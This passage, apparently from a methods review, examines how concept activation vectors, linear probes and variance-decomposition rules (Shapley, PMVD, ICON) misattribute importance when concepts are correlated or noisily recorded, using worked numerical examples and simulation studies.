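| +1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.5 |

A clean probe, which uses only the gender feature, classifies everyone correctly, and its nearest samples lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights gender and profession 2 to 1 also classifies everyone correctly, but its nearest samples lie at a distance of 2.5/√5 = 1.12. This is the widest possible margin, so max-margin training produces this second probe. Its direction is 27 degrees away from the gender feature. Profession is uncorrelated with the gender label across the four samples, and it influences the probe only because it matches the label in the two samples nearest to the boundary.

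The proof generalises this. Take the clean probe and tilt its direction by a small angle θ towards the task features. If a nearest sample was at distance m, its new distance is

m · cos θ + t · sin θ,

where t is positive because the task features put the sample on the correct side. For small angles, the tilt costs about mθ²/2 and gains about tθ, so the gain is larger. Samples farther from the boundary may lose some distance, but they have distance to spare. Some tilted probe therefore has a wider margin than the clean one. When the concept has only one feature, the assumption about the nearest samples is necessary as well as sufficient, so without it the probe stays clean.

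The lemma covers max-margin training. It also covers logistic regression without a penalty, which under mild conditions approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough. It does not give the size of the unwanted weight. Many CAVs fall outside its scope, since their classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy according to Nicolson and colleagues. But the reason for mixing is more obvious in these cases, because correlated features can reduce the errors that the concept's own features leave. Kumar and colleagues also prove that methods which rely on such a probe to erase a concept can damage features needed for the task.

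### Entangled directions

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement in terms of projections. Let v₁ be the CAV of a first concept. It is entangled with a second concept if

a⁺ · v₁ > a⁻ · v₁

for all activations a⁺ from inputs that show the second concept and all activations a⁻ from inputs that lack it. In other words, v₁ would serve as a CAV for the second concept too. Noisy data will rarely satisfy this for every pair of inputs, so in practice researchers compare two CAVs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

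*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that moving activations along one feature direction also changes any other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. For example, in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "nurse".

For TCAV, the consequence is credit for concepts that the network does not use. Take a layer with two units. The first unit holds a person's sex, the second holds income plus noise, and the output depends only on the first:

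a₁ = sex
a₂ = income + noise
output = a₁.

All three sources have variance 1, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5. To predict income, least squares gives the first unit a weight of 0.29 and the second a weight of 0.43. The first unit's weight is this large because the second unit is noisy and sex helps predict income. The output rises whenever a₁ rises, so moving along this direction raises the output for every input, and income gets a TCAV score of 1. Nicolson and colleagues found this kind of false positive in a trained network, where the colour red scored highly because it was correlated with a shape the network used.

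One recommendation is to compare the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any TCAV score, and to bear in mind that a positive score may come from entanglement. A high cosine similarity between two CAVs is a sign that their scores are not separate findings, but it cannot identify the concept that the network uses.

### Pattern CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed replacing the filter with a pattern. They reverse the regression and predict each unit's activation from the concept label t, which gives the direction

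v = Cov(a, t) / Var(t).

For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern CAV points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it. It ignores suppressors, and unlike the filter, it does not change direction relative to the concept when the units have very different scales. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier that was insensitive to a concept and then rotated the direction of the noise. The filter's sensitivity score varied with the rotation and could be positive or negative, while the pattern's stayed at zero.

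They also tested real networks on images to which they had added artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on 1% of melanoma photographs. They measured each concept's true direction by comparing the activations for an image with and without it. In VGG16, an image network, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the filter at all 13 convolutional layers and in all three datasets. The filter was better at detecting which images contained the concept, so high probe accuracy does not show that a CAV points in the concept's true direction.

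Pahde and colleagues then retrained the networks to ignore the estimated direction. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a heatmap method attributed to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern CAV, but with filters it fell only to between 0.54 and 0.60. In two other architectures, the pattern CAV and filters gave almost the same results (0.28 against 0.29, and 0.52 against 0.55), so the practical benefit varies widely between networks.

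Pahde and colleagues leave the problem of correlated concepts to future work. The pattern CAV comes from a regression with one predictor, so it has omitted-variable bias. In the example with sex and income, the pattern for income is (0.5, 1). The entry for the sex unit should be 0 but is 0.5, the slope of sex on income. A TCAV score based on this pattern would again be 1. If the second unit recorded income without noise, the filter would correctly be (0, 1), but the pattern would still be (0.5, 1). Switching from filters to patterns therefore removes the errors caused by noise but can introduce errors caused by correlation.

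*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that when an artefact is correlated with the features that define the class, the pattern represents a blend of the two. It suggests taking all samples from one class, for instance melanoma photographs with and without a ruler. This removes the correlation with the class, but within the class the ruler may still be correlated with a certain hospital or with older patients. A continuous outcome such as age has no classes, so the auditor would have to compare people of similar age.

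### Regularised probes

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examined another fault of filters. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions that are uncorrelated across the dataset. A regression probe's weight on each component is then

w = Cov(component, concept) / (variance of component + λ/n),

where n is the number of samples and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. If a component has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the concept, its weight is 10. A component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. The probe thus points mostly along a direction in which the activations barely move. Setting λ/n to 0.01 cuts the first weight to 0.1 and leaves the second almost unchanged.

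In an experiment on the language model Llama-2-7B, researchers trained probes to predict a named person's year of birth from the activations. To check whether the model used a probe's direction, they replaced one person's value along that direction with a second person's and observed whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. With the ordinary least squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with a ridge probe and 6.4 with a direction trained on the interventions. The ridge probe was 26 degrees from that trained direction, while the ordinary least squares probe was 85 degrees from it, which is nearly perpendicular.

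Yet the ordinary probe fitted the birth years best. In Llama, testing on held-out people revealed the problem, because the ordinary probe's error was larger than the ridge probe's. The same test did not reveal it in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. There, the ordinary probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though moving along the ordinary probe's direction had virtually no effect on the output. Good validation accuracy is therefore not enough to trust a direction.

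A ridge penalty is easy to add but solves only part of the problem. Emneby and colleagues chose its strength, λ, by how well the interventions worked, which requires knowing what the output should become when the concept changes. This is clear for birth years, but an auditor testing whether a brain-age network uses income does not know it in advance. The results also cover only regression probes and a single large language model, and ridge is not guaranteed to find the direction the network uses.

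The penalty also does little to separate correlated concepts, because a layer can encode them along high-variance directions. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the concept, so they point in the same direction as the pattern CAV. In the noise-free version of the sex and income example, a strong penalty would turn the correct filter (0, 1) towards the incorrect (0.5, 1).

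### Forcing directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, address correlated concepts directly. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties both appear almost exclusively in pictures of men, and their pattern CAVs point in similar directions. Erogullari and colleagues fit all the CAVs together and add a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular:

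total loss = loss of the pattern CAVs + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the CAVs, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities if each has length one. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is zero only when all the CAVs are perpendicular.

They then edited photographs with an image generator by moving its internal representation along the necktie direction. The original CAV added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses. The orthogonalised CAV added the necktie with much less effect on the rest of the face. In a second test, they put timestamps on 40% of the pictures of blond people and almost none of the others, and added white boxes that often accompanied the timestamps. Removing the original timestamp direction from the network trained on these pictures clearly reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures. When they removed the orthogonalised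 direction instead, the network did well on both unaltered pictures and timestamped ones.

The penalty can make some CAVs worse at representing their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues measured how well each CAV still separated images with and without its concept. At moderate settings, the average hardly changed, but "Pale Skin" improved while "Young" became worse. Very large values of α produced perpendicular directions that no longer represented their concepts. Good separation also cannot confirm that an orthogonalised CAV matches the network's own direction, because Pahde and colleagues had found that filters separate images better than patterns while pointing less accurately. The editing and removal tests are stronger evidence, though they involve visually distinct objects that can easily appear without each other.

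Other concepts overlap in meaning. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports directions for 1,036 concepts in language models. In one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the directions for "warmth vs coldness" and "empathy vs indifference" had a cosine similarity of 0.94, which is an angle of about 19 degrees. The median similarity between warmth and the other concepts was 0.16. Making the two directions perpendicular would require turning each by about 35 degrees, and it is doubtful that the new empathy direction would still represent empathy. Body mass index and waist circumference pose the same problem in a medical audit.

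Even for concepts with distinct meanings, nothing obliges a network to store them along perpendicular directions. Suppose that a layer encodes sex along (1, 0) and income along (0.6, 0.8), that the two again have a correlation of 0.5, and that the output is 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂. The income terms cancel, so the output is simply 0.8 times sex. If orthogonalisation turns both pattern CAVs outwards by the same amount until they are perpendicular, the results for income are:

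| Direction used for income | Coordinates | Sensitivity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern CAV | (0.81, 0.59) | +0.29 |
| Orthogonalised CAV | (0.32, 0.95) | −0.32 |
| True direction | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

The TCAV score for income would go from 1 to 0, replacing a spurious positive effect with an equally spurious negative one. If the true directions had been perpendicular, the same procedure would have recovered them exactly. An auditor usually cannot tell which case applies, and as Rane and colleagues point out, the representation alone is not enough to separate two concepts that almost always occur together.

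The angle between the directions can be estimated from the data, so it need not be fixed in advance. Regressing each unit on sex and income together would recover (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in a large sample if enough people differ in one variable but not the other.

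## Joint methods and how they divide shared variance

Regressing the activation on sex and income together removed income's false credit, because income had no effect of its own. When two correlated concepts both have an effect, the regression still leaves a choice to make. Take a unit that depends on two concepts with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6:

h = 0.6 · c₁ + 0.2 · c₂ + e.

The noise e brings the variance of h to 1. Together the concepts explain

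0.6² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.144 = 0.544.

The 0.144 arises because people with a high c₁ also tend to have a high c₂, so the two effects often push h in the same direction, and neither variable alone accounts for it.

### One R², several divisions

The correlation with h is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.72 for c₁ and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 for c₂. Their squares are the marginal R² values, 0.518 and 0.314. These sum to 0.832, more than the joint R² of 0.544, because both include the shared variance.

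Unique R² leaves out the shared variance. Dropping c₁ from the full model lowers R² by 0.544 − 0.314 = 0.230, and dropping c₂ lowers it by 0.544 − 0.518 = 0.026. The remaining 0.288 is credited to neither concept. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) show in *Feature Importance* that in a linear model this drop is the squared coefficient times the part of the concept's variance that the other concepts cannot predict. Here the drops are 0.36 × 0.64 for c₁ and 0.04 × 0.64 for c₂. A concept with a large coefficient therefore has a unique R² near zero if the auditor has also recorded a near-copy of it. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to divide the drop by the unpredictable part of the variance, which gives the squared coefficients, 0.36 and 0.04.

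Sequential allocation, which statisticians call Type I sums of squares, enters the concepts one at a time and credits each with the resulting rise in R². If c₁ enters first, it gets 0.518 and c₂ gets 0.026. If c₂ enters first, it gets 0.314 and c₁ gets 0.230. The total is 0.544 in either order. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, considers the rule unacceptable because it depends on the order, except in the rare cases where the predictors have a natural order.

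The Shapley rule, which comes from game theory, averages the sequential results over all possible orders. This gives c₁ (0.518 + 0.230)/2 = 0.374 and c₂ (0.314 + 0.026)/2 = 0.170. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that with two predictors, the rule splits the shared part equally between them. Statisticians also call the method LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described it in 1980. BHT Berlin's *relaimpo*, a software package for such measures, uses that name.

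Averaging over orders takes a lot of computation. An audit with 31 predictors (30 concepts and the outcome) requires about 2 billion regressions, one for each of the 2³¹ subsets. Johnson's relative weights are a substitute that requires less computation. The method replaces the predictors with the most similar set of uncorrelated variables, measures how much variance each of these explains, and divides that variance among the original predictors. With two predictors, the result is identical to Shapley's. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) reports that Johnson's weights came closer to the averaging rule than an earlier shortcut did in 28 of 31 datasets.

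Another rule, PMVD, also averages over orders but gives more weight to those that start with the predictors that contribute most on their own. With two predictors it divides the total in proportion to their unique R². According to Grömping, it is the only known rule that never gives a negative share and always gives zero to a predictor whose coefficient is zero.

| Rule | c₁ | c₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
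| Marginal R² | 0.518 | 0.314 | 0.832 |
| Unique R² | 0.230 | 0.026 | 0.256 |
| Squared coefficient | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.400 |
| Sequential, c₁ first | 0.518 | 0.026 | 0.544 |
| Sequential, c₂ first | 0.314 | 0.230 | 0.544 |
| Shapley | 0.374 | 0.170 | 0.544 |
| PMVD | 0.490 | 0.054 | 0.544 |

More data would not settle which row is right. Every rule uses the same three correlations and the same fitted regression, so the predictions and coefficients are identical. In particular, h rises by 0.6 under every rule when c₁ rises by one unit and c₂ stays the same. The rules differ only in how they label the variance that both concepts could explain, which is a matter of convention.

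The choice therefore depends on the purpose. Unique R² suits an auditor who wants to know whether a concept adds anything the other recorded concepts could not account for, while Shapley suits one who wants every informative concept to get some credit. Suppose a network uses only income, but sex influences income. Sex then has a coefficient of zero, so unique R² and PMVD both give it no credit, although an auditor concerned with the treatment of women would want to see it. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) points out more generally that the averaging rule is compatible with any causal structure among the predictors, including one where some coefficients are zero.

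In a search for shortcuts, however, crediting a variable for variance it shares with others produces false positives. In the earlier example, where the unit depended only on sex, Shapley gives income 0.08, half of its marginal R². Verdinelli and Wasserman object to the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features, because a feature with no effect can get a large value. Grömping sees no convincing theoretical basis for any of the rules and recommends them only for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject.

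The term "shared variance" can mislead because the shared part can be negative. In the example where the activation rose with s and fell with body weight, the total R² was 0.48, and the unique R² was 0.48 for s and 0.12 for weight. The unique parts sum to 0.60, so the shared part is −0.12. Each concept explains more when the other is in the model, and there is no overlap to divide.

### When concepts nearly coincide

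Strong correlation also makes the coefficients themselves hard to estimate. The sampling variance of a concept's coefficient b is approximately

Var(b) = noise variance / [n · Var(c) · (1 − R²_c)],

where n is the number of people and R²_c is the share of the concept's variance that the other concepts explain. The factor 1/(1 − R²_c) is called the variance inflation factor. With two concepts it is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 10.3 at a correlation of 0.95. At 0.95, the auditor thus needs about ten times as many people as with uncorrelated concepts to estimate the coefficient equally well.

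In the opening example with 500 people, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of c₂ runs from about 0.13 to 0.27. If the correlation were 0.95 and the noise the same, it would run from 0.01 to 0.39. The interval can also widen when no two concepts are strongly correlated. For example, a concept with a correlation of only 0.3 with each of nine concepts that are uncorrelated with each other shares 81% of its variance with them, which gives an inflation factor of 5.3.

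At a correlation of 0.95, c₁ and c₂ together explain 0.628 of the variance, but their unique R² values are only 0.035 and 0.004, which leaves 94% of the explained variance unassigned. Shapley gives them 0.33 and 0.30, though c₁'s coefficient is three times c₂'s. *The Importance of Variable Importance* lists narrow confidence intervals under correlated predictors as a property of Shapley's averaging rule. These narrow intervals are little evidence of which concept the unit depends on, because the rule splits the shared variance equally either way. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that the importance of one variable among perfectly correlated ones should be impossible to estimate, and that an infinitely wide interval is the appropriate result.

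An auditor can often avoid dividing shared variance between near-copies by treating them as a group. Removing waist circumference and body mass index together shows how much the two explain beyond all the other variables, and this figure stays stable however closely they are correlated. However, the result describes body size in general rather than either measure separately.

Large concept sets can also inflate R², because each irrelevant concept added to a regression raises it by chance, by about (1 − R²)/n, where n is the number of people. If the concepts really explain 10% of a layer's variance, the audit includes 500 people and 25 of the concepts are irrelevant, those 25 will raise R² by about 4.5 percentage points in total. Scoring the regression on held-out people removes this inflation on average.

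### Concepts recorded with error

A joint method can only adjust for the concepts as someone recorded them. In the sex and income example, h = 0.8 · sex + e, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Suppose that the recorded sex has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that true sex explains 70% of its variance. For a variable with two equally common categories, about one wrong entry in twelve would have this effect. The recorded variable then has a correlation of √0.7 × 0.8 = 0.67 with h and √0.7 × 0.5 = 0.42 with income. The unique R² of income is

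(0.40 − 0.67 × 0.42)² / (1 − 0.42²) = 0.12² / 0.825 = 0.017.

Income still gets 1.7% of the variance, when the correct figure is zero. Sex is usually recorded far more accurately than this, but mood, diet and drinking habits are not. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) cites pooled American studies in which self-reports explained less than 10% of the variance in true energy intake. With a control that poor, adjustment would reduce income's share only from 0.16 to 0.13.

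Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation was still significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of the runs.

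Larger samples make this error more likely because the leftover association is real and becomes easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test at the 5% level would wrongly credit a variable when both it and the control had a reliability of 0.8, a conventional standard in psychology. With 300 people and correlations of 0.4, the rate was 9%. With 30,000 people and correlations of 0.2, it was 25%. Lowering the reliability to 0.4 in the larger study raised the rate to 76%.

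Westfall and Yarkoni also found that the error rate was highest at moderate reliability. Zoh and colleagues traced this to the assumption that both variables are equally unreliable. At very low reliability, the variable of interest is too noisy to show an association with anything. If that variable is measured without error, a less reliable control always leaves a larger spurious association, so measuring the control more accurately helps. An auditor who knows the control's reliability can also correct the correlations before fitting the regression. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error in the analysis.

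Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to clean the concepts themselves, because an unrecorded factor might influence both the image and the concept annotations. Their method replaces each person's concept value with the average for people with the same outcome, then trains a model to predict these averages from the image. They suggest using the cleaned values for TCAV as well. The averages are free of the unrecorded factor if it is independent of the outcome, and the method improved results in simulations that assumed this independence.

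Biomedical confounders typically violate the assumption, because sex or hospital is often related to the diagnosis. The averaging also discards information that a joint method needs. With two diagnostic groups, each cleaned concept takes only two values, so all concepts that differ between the groups become perfectly correlated. For brain age, averaging would replace each person's employment status with the retirement rate at their age, which depends only on age.

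### The ICON algorithm

ICON decomposition, the method that Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, is a form of sequential allocation for layers with many units. The name stands for Independent Canonical Concept. The auditor first places the q concepts and the outcome y side by side in one table with a row for each person:

C = [c₁, c₂, …, c_q, y].

The method standardizes every column of C and every unit in the activation table H to mean 0 and variance 1. C includes the outcome, age, alongside the concepts, so the method should attribute variance to age rather than to a concept that merely correlates with it.

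The algorithm then applies partial least squares, a technique for finding linear associations between two large sets of variables that are correlated among themselves. It looks for weights u on the units and v on the columns of C, both of length one, that

maximise Cov(Hu, Cv).

The weighted sum a = Hu summarises the activations, and k = Cv is a blend of concepts. The vector u is in effect a CAV for the blend. The algorithm subtracts from H everything that a predicts linearly and from C everything that k predicts:

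H ← H − a·gᵀ, with g = Hᵀa / (aᵀa)
C ← C − k·dᵀ, with d = Cᵀk / (kᵀk).

The method repeats the search on what is left after the subtraction to find a second pair, then a third, and stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between H and C. The subtraction makes the activation summaries a₁, a₂ and so on uncorrelated, so the variances they account for can be added.

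Each summary a_i goes into a regression on all the original concepts and the outcome. If this regression has an R² of R_i², the pair's importance is

Imp(pair i) = ‖g_i‖² · Var(a_i) · R_i² / Var(H),

where Var(H) is the summed variance of all the units. The factor ‖g_i‖² · Var(a_i) is the amount of the layer's variance that a_i accounts for, and R_i² is the share of this that the concepts and outcome explain.

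To divide a pair's importance, ICON ranks the concepts and the outcome by their squared weights in v and enters them into the regression for a_i in that order. Let Δ_ik be the extra variance of a_i that concept k explains when it enters. Its total importance is

Imp(c_k) = Σ_i ‖g_i‖² · Δ_ik / Var(H).

The unexplained share is 1 minus the importance of all the concepts and the outcome. The shares in every layer sum to 1, whether the concepts are categories or measurements, so the auditor can follow a concept's share from layer to layer. Rane and colleagues recommend following concepts across layers instead of relying on one layer, and including every recorded concept.

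When a network has a single output, u has only one unit to weight, and the weights in v are proportional to the correlations between the concepts and the output. ICON then ranks the concepts by marginal R² and enters them in that order. In the opening example, it assigns 0.518 to c₁ and 0.026 to c₂, leaving 0.456 unexplained. When the unit depends only on sex, ICON assigns 0.64 to sex and nothing to income. It also detects the effect of body weight that marginal R² missed, and assigns it 0.12.

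Rane and colleagues state that ICON, like linear probes, assumes linear encoding. If a unit responded to how far a person's weight was from the average in either direction, its correlation with weight could be zero, and the response would count as unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that the layer encodes a recorded concept non-linearly or that an important concept is missing from the records. ICON does not yet distinguish between these cases, and it cannot identify a missing concept. A missing concept also distorts the other scores. If nobody recorded sex, income would get 0.16, the same false credit as before.

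The stopping rule can also make the algorithm miss a variable that few units in a wide layer encode. Suppose 200 units copy a person's age and one copies the scanner site, which is unrelated to age. The pair for scanner site would hold about 0.5% of the squared covariance, so the algorithm would stop before extracting it. The network's final step might still rely heavily on that one unit. In that case the site would reappear at the output, which is a good reason to look at several layers.

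### The cost of crediting the strongest first

Rane and colleagues present the ordering as a convention for screening, chosen to reduce false positives. It does this well when one concept is clearly dominant, and in their simulations the scores of irrelevant concepts barely rose with their correlation to relevant ones. The convention works less well when two concepts matter about equally. Suppose that c₁ and c₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and that

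h = 0.50 · c₁ + 0.45 · c₂ + e.

The correlations with h are 0.905 for c₁ and 0.900 for c₂. ICON gives 0.819 to c₁ and 0.038 to c₂, a ratio of more than 20 to 1 for two nearly equal effects. With 500 people, sampling error would reverse the order in roughly a quarter of samples, and the auditor would then report c₂ as the dominant concept. The squared weights in v are 0.503 and 0.497, which shows that the two concepts contribute nearly equally. Rane and colleagues note that these weights show which concepts share variance, so an auditor should read them along with the scores.

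Strongest-first can also hide a shortcut behind the outcome. Suppose that a disease score depends on sex and on some biological feature that nobody recorded, with the two unrelated:

y = 0.6 · sex + 0.8 · biology.

A network that reads both from the scan and combines them in the same way has the output ŷ = y. Sex is responsible for 36% of the output's variance, but the outcome has a correlation of 1 with the output, so it enters first and receives all the credit. Sex's ICON score and unique R² are therefore both zero. If the auditor leaves the outcome out, sex gets the correct score of 0.36. However, this also restores the credit of concepts that merely correlate with the outcome, and the auditor cannot distinguish the two cases from the output alone. A concept that scores highly only when the outcome is left out should therefore be checked by other means.

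ICON can still produce false positives, too. In the earlier example with four relevant concepts, a fifth, irrelevant concept had the highest marginal R², at 0.52. At a single output, ICON would enter this concept first and give it 0.52 of the 0.64 that the concepts explain, whereas unique R² would correctly give it zero. The simulations did not include this case for the recorded concepts, because each correlated but irrelevant concept was tied to only one relevant concept.

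Whether false alarms or missed concepts matter more depends on how the auditor uses the result. A short list is easier to follow up, and each false alarm takes time to check with another experiment. But in a safety audit, missing a concept can be the more serious mistake, because a model that relies on an undetected shortcut may be used on patients.

### Testing for conditional independence

Some methods test only whether a concept is related to the output once the other concepts are known, without dividing the shared variance. Teneggi and Sulam's c-SKIT uses a series of bets to test the conditional null hypothesis that no such relation exists.

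Take income as the concept and sex as the only other one. For each new person, the test draws a substitute income at random from the incomes of people of the same sex. If the output depends only on sex, the substitute fits the person's output as well as the real income does. If the output also depends on income, the real value should fit better. The test learns a scoring function ρ from earlier people that tries to tell real combinations from substituted ones, and computes the payoff

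κ = tanh[ρ(ŷ, real income, sex) − ρ(ŷ, substitute income, sex)],

which always lies between −1 and 1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction v of it on each person, so that

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + v · κ).

The test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. Under the null hypothesis the payoff is zero on average, so the game is fair, and wealth that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With stakes of 0.4 and payoffs of 0.5, the wealth would grow by 20% per person and the test would reject after 17 people. Teneggi and Sulam rank the concepts by the number of people needed for rejection, reasoning that stronger dependence should lead to faster rejection. They found this pattern in their experiments but have no proof of it.

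An audit with 30 concepts requires 30 tests. Teneggi and Sulam control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. With m concepts, the first must reach a wealth of m/α, the second m/(2α), the third m/(3α), and so on. In the 30-concept audit with α = 0.05, the thresholds start at 600, 300 and 200 and fall to 20 for the last concept. The guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, which matters here because the concepts are correlated.

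The guarantee requires the substitutes to come from the right distribution. Teneggi and Sulam knew this distribution exactly in simulations but had to estimate it for real images, which they consider practical for about 20 concepts. The test also depends on the scoring function. In one simulation, a linear version never rejected the null hypothesis, no matter how strongly the output depended on the concept, while a more flexible version worked. Finally, concept values can come from projecting activations onto concept vectors instead of from annotations. If a vector is entangled, the concept it measures is entangled before the test begins.

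With photographs of ten animal species, the concepts that c-SKIT ranked highest matched the animals' actual attributes with an F1 score of 0.57 (1 is a perfect match). The same paper's marginal test, which ignores the other concepts, scored 0.65. But a conditional test like c-SKIT should pass over an attribute that the animal has if others already supply the same information, so the higher score doesn't make the marginal test better at finding what a network uses.

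Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no conditional independence test can work for all distributions when the controls are continuous variables such as age. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5%, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

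To see why, suppose that the output depends on income even among people of the same age. Suppose also that there is a second world in which each person's exact age encodes their income in the digits after the tenth decimal place. In that world, age determines income, so income adds nothing once age is known, and the null hypothesis is true. The data from the two worlds look practically identical, so any test that detects the dependence in the first world must give a false positive in the second.

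Every useful test of conditional independence needs an assumption that rules out cases such as ages containing hidden incomes, even though nobody expects them. Unconditional tests don't need one, because shuffling one variable always shows how the data would look if the variables were independent. The theorem also doesn't apply if the auditor knows the distribution of the concept given the controls, as c-SKIT assumes, or if the controls are categories. With categories, the auditor can test within each group, but 29 yes-or-no controls create over 500 million groups.

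Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, turns the assumption into a question of how well two regressions predict. One regression predicts the output from the controls, and the other predicts the concept from the controls. Any method will do, including non-linear ones. For each person i, the auditor multiplies the two prediction errors:

R_i = (output_i − predicted output_i) × (concept_i − predicted concept_i).

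The test statistic is

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If the null hypothesis is true and the two regressions are accurate enough, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The regressions are accurate enough when the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, is well below 1/n. With 10,000 people, an error well below 0.01 in each regression would be enough. For a hidden layer, the auditor can compute T for every unit and use the largest absolute value, with a threshold adjusted for the number of units.

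The test misses any dependence that leaves the two errors uncorrelated. If a network gave higher risk scores to people with very low or very high weight, the two effects could cancel and T would stay near zero. The same could happen if a concept raised the output for men and lowered it for women. Rane and colleagues used this test to check some of ICON's brain-imaging results.

### Tests and shares of variance

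A significance test measures how strong the evidence is for some dependence, while a share of variance measures its size, so the two can disagree. In a large sample, a conditional test, like a marginal one, can reject the null hypothesis for a concept with a tiny share, and in a small sample it can miss a concept with a larger share. In the opening example, c₂ explains 2.6% of the total variance on its own, but with 50 people a test would miss it more than half the time. The ICON formulas give no margin of error, so an auditor would have to estimate one, for instance by repeating the analysis on resampled data.

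Conditional tests also share the problems of joint regression. If two concepts are nearly identical, a test of each one given the other may reject neither null hypothesis, even if the network depends heavily on what they have in common. And if sex is recorded with a reliability of 0.7, income carries information about the output beyond recorded sex, even though the network doesn't use income. The partial correlation between income and the output is then 0.18, high enough for a correct test to reject the null hypothesis in about 98% of samples of 500 people.

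## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When two methods disagree about a real cohort, the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows which concepts the network depends on. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the dependence themselves. They make a property useless for the task, generate images from known causes, or paste an artefact into chosen photographs, then check whether a method recovers what they put in.

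### A property that cannot help the network

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* reports an early experiment of this kind. Its networks classified pairs of English sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 out of 393,000, so that tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then fitted probes for tense to both sets of networks.

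Across four architectures, the probes recovered tense with 78–83% accuracy from networks whose task did not require it, and with 80–83% accuracy from networks whose task did. Guessing gives 50%. The results were similar when the probes predicted whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, probes recovered tense with only about 60–64% accuracy, again about equally well whether or not tense could help with the task. Many medical-image networks likewise start from weights trained on everyday photographs, so a probe may find concepts that the networks did not learn during medical training and do not use for the medical task.

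To measure how much credit a concept borrows from its correlates, however, someone has to vary the correlation and hold everything else fixed.

### The ToyBrains simulation

Rane and colleagues did this with ToyBrains, a simulator of their own that draws small images of coloured shapes. Sixteen attributes set the position, colour and intensity of the shapes. A yes-or-no outcome stands for a diagnosis, and 100 concepts stand for the records of a cohort:

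| Role of the concept | Number | Affects the image | Affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 2 | yes | yes |
| Visible in the image only | 13 | yes | no |
| Related to the outcome only | 3 | no | yes |
| Correlated with one of the 15 concepts that affect the image | 60 | no | no |
| Unrelated to everything | 22 | no | no |

The 60 correlated concepts have correlations of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with their partners, with 20 concepts at each level. Another variable affects both the image and the outcome but is not in any record, like an unannotated disease marker. The methods can credit it only through the outcome.

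The networks see only the image, so a concept that doesn't affect the image cannot affect the activations. This gives 85 of the 100 concepts a true importance of exactly zero. For each of the other 15, and for the unrecorded signal, the true importance in a layer with activations H is

Imp(z) = Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H),

where do(z) means setting the variable z to a value from outside, whatever the other variables are. The numerator measures how much the average activation moves when z changes. Rane and colleagues did not have to redraw any images to calculate it. The 16 causes are independent of one another and nothing else influences them, so the average activation among images that happen to have a given z equals the average after setting z to that value.

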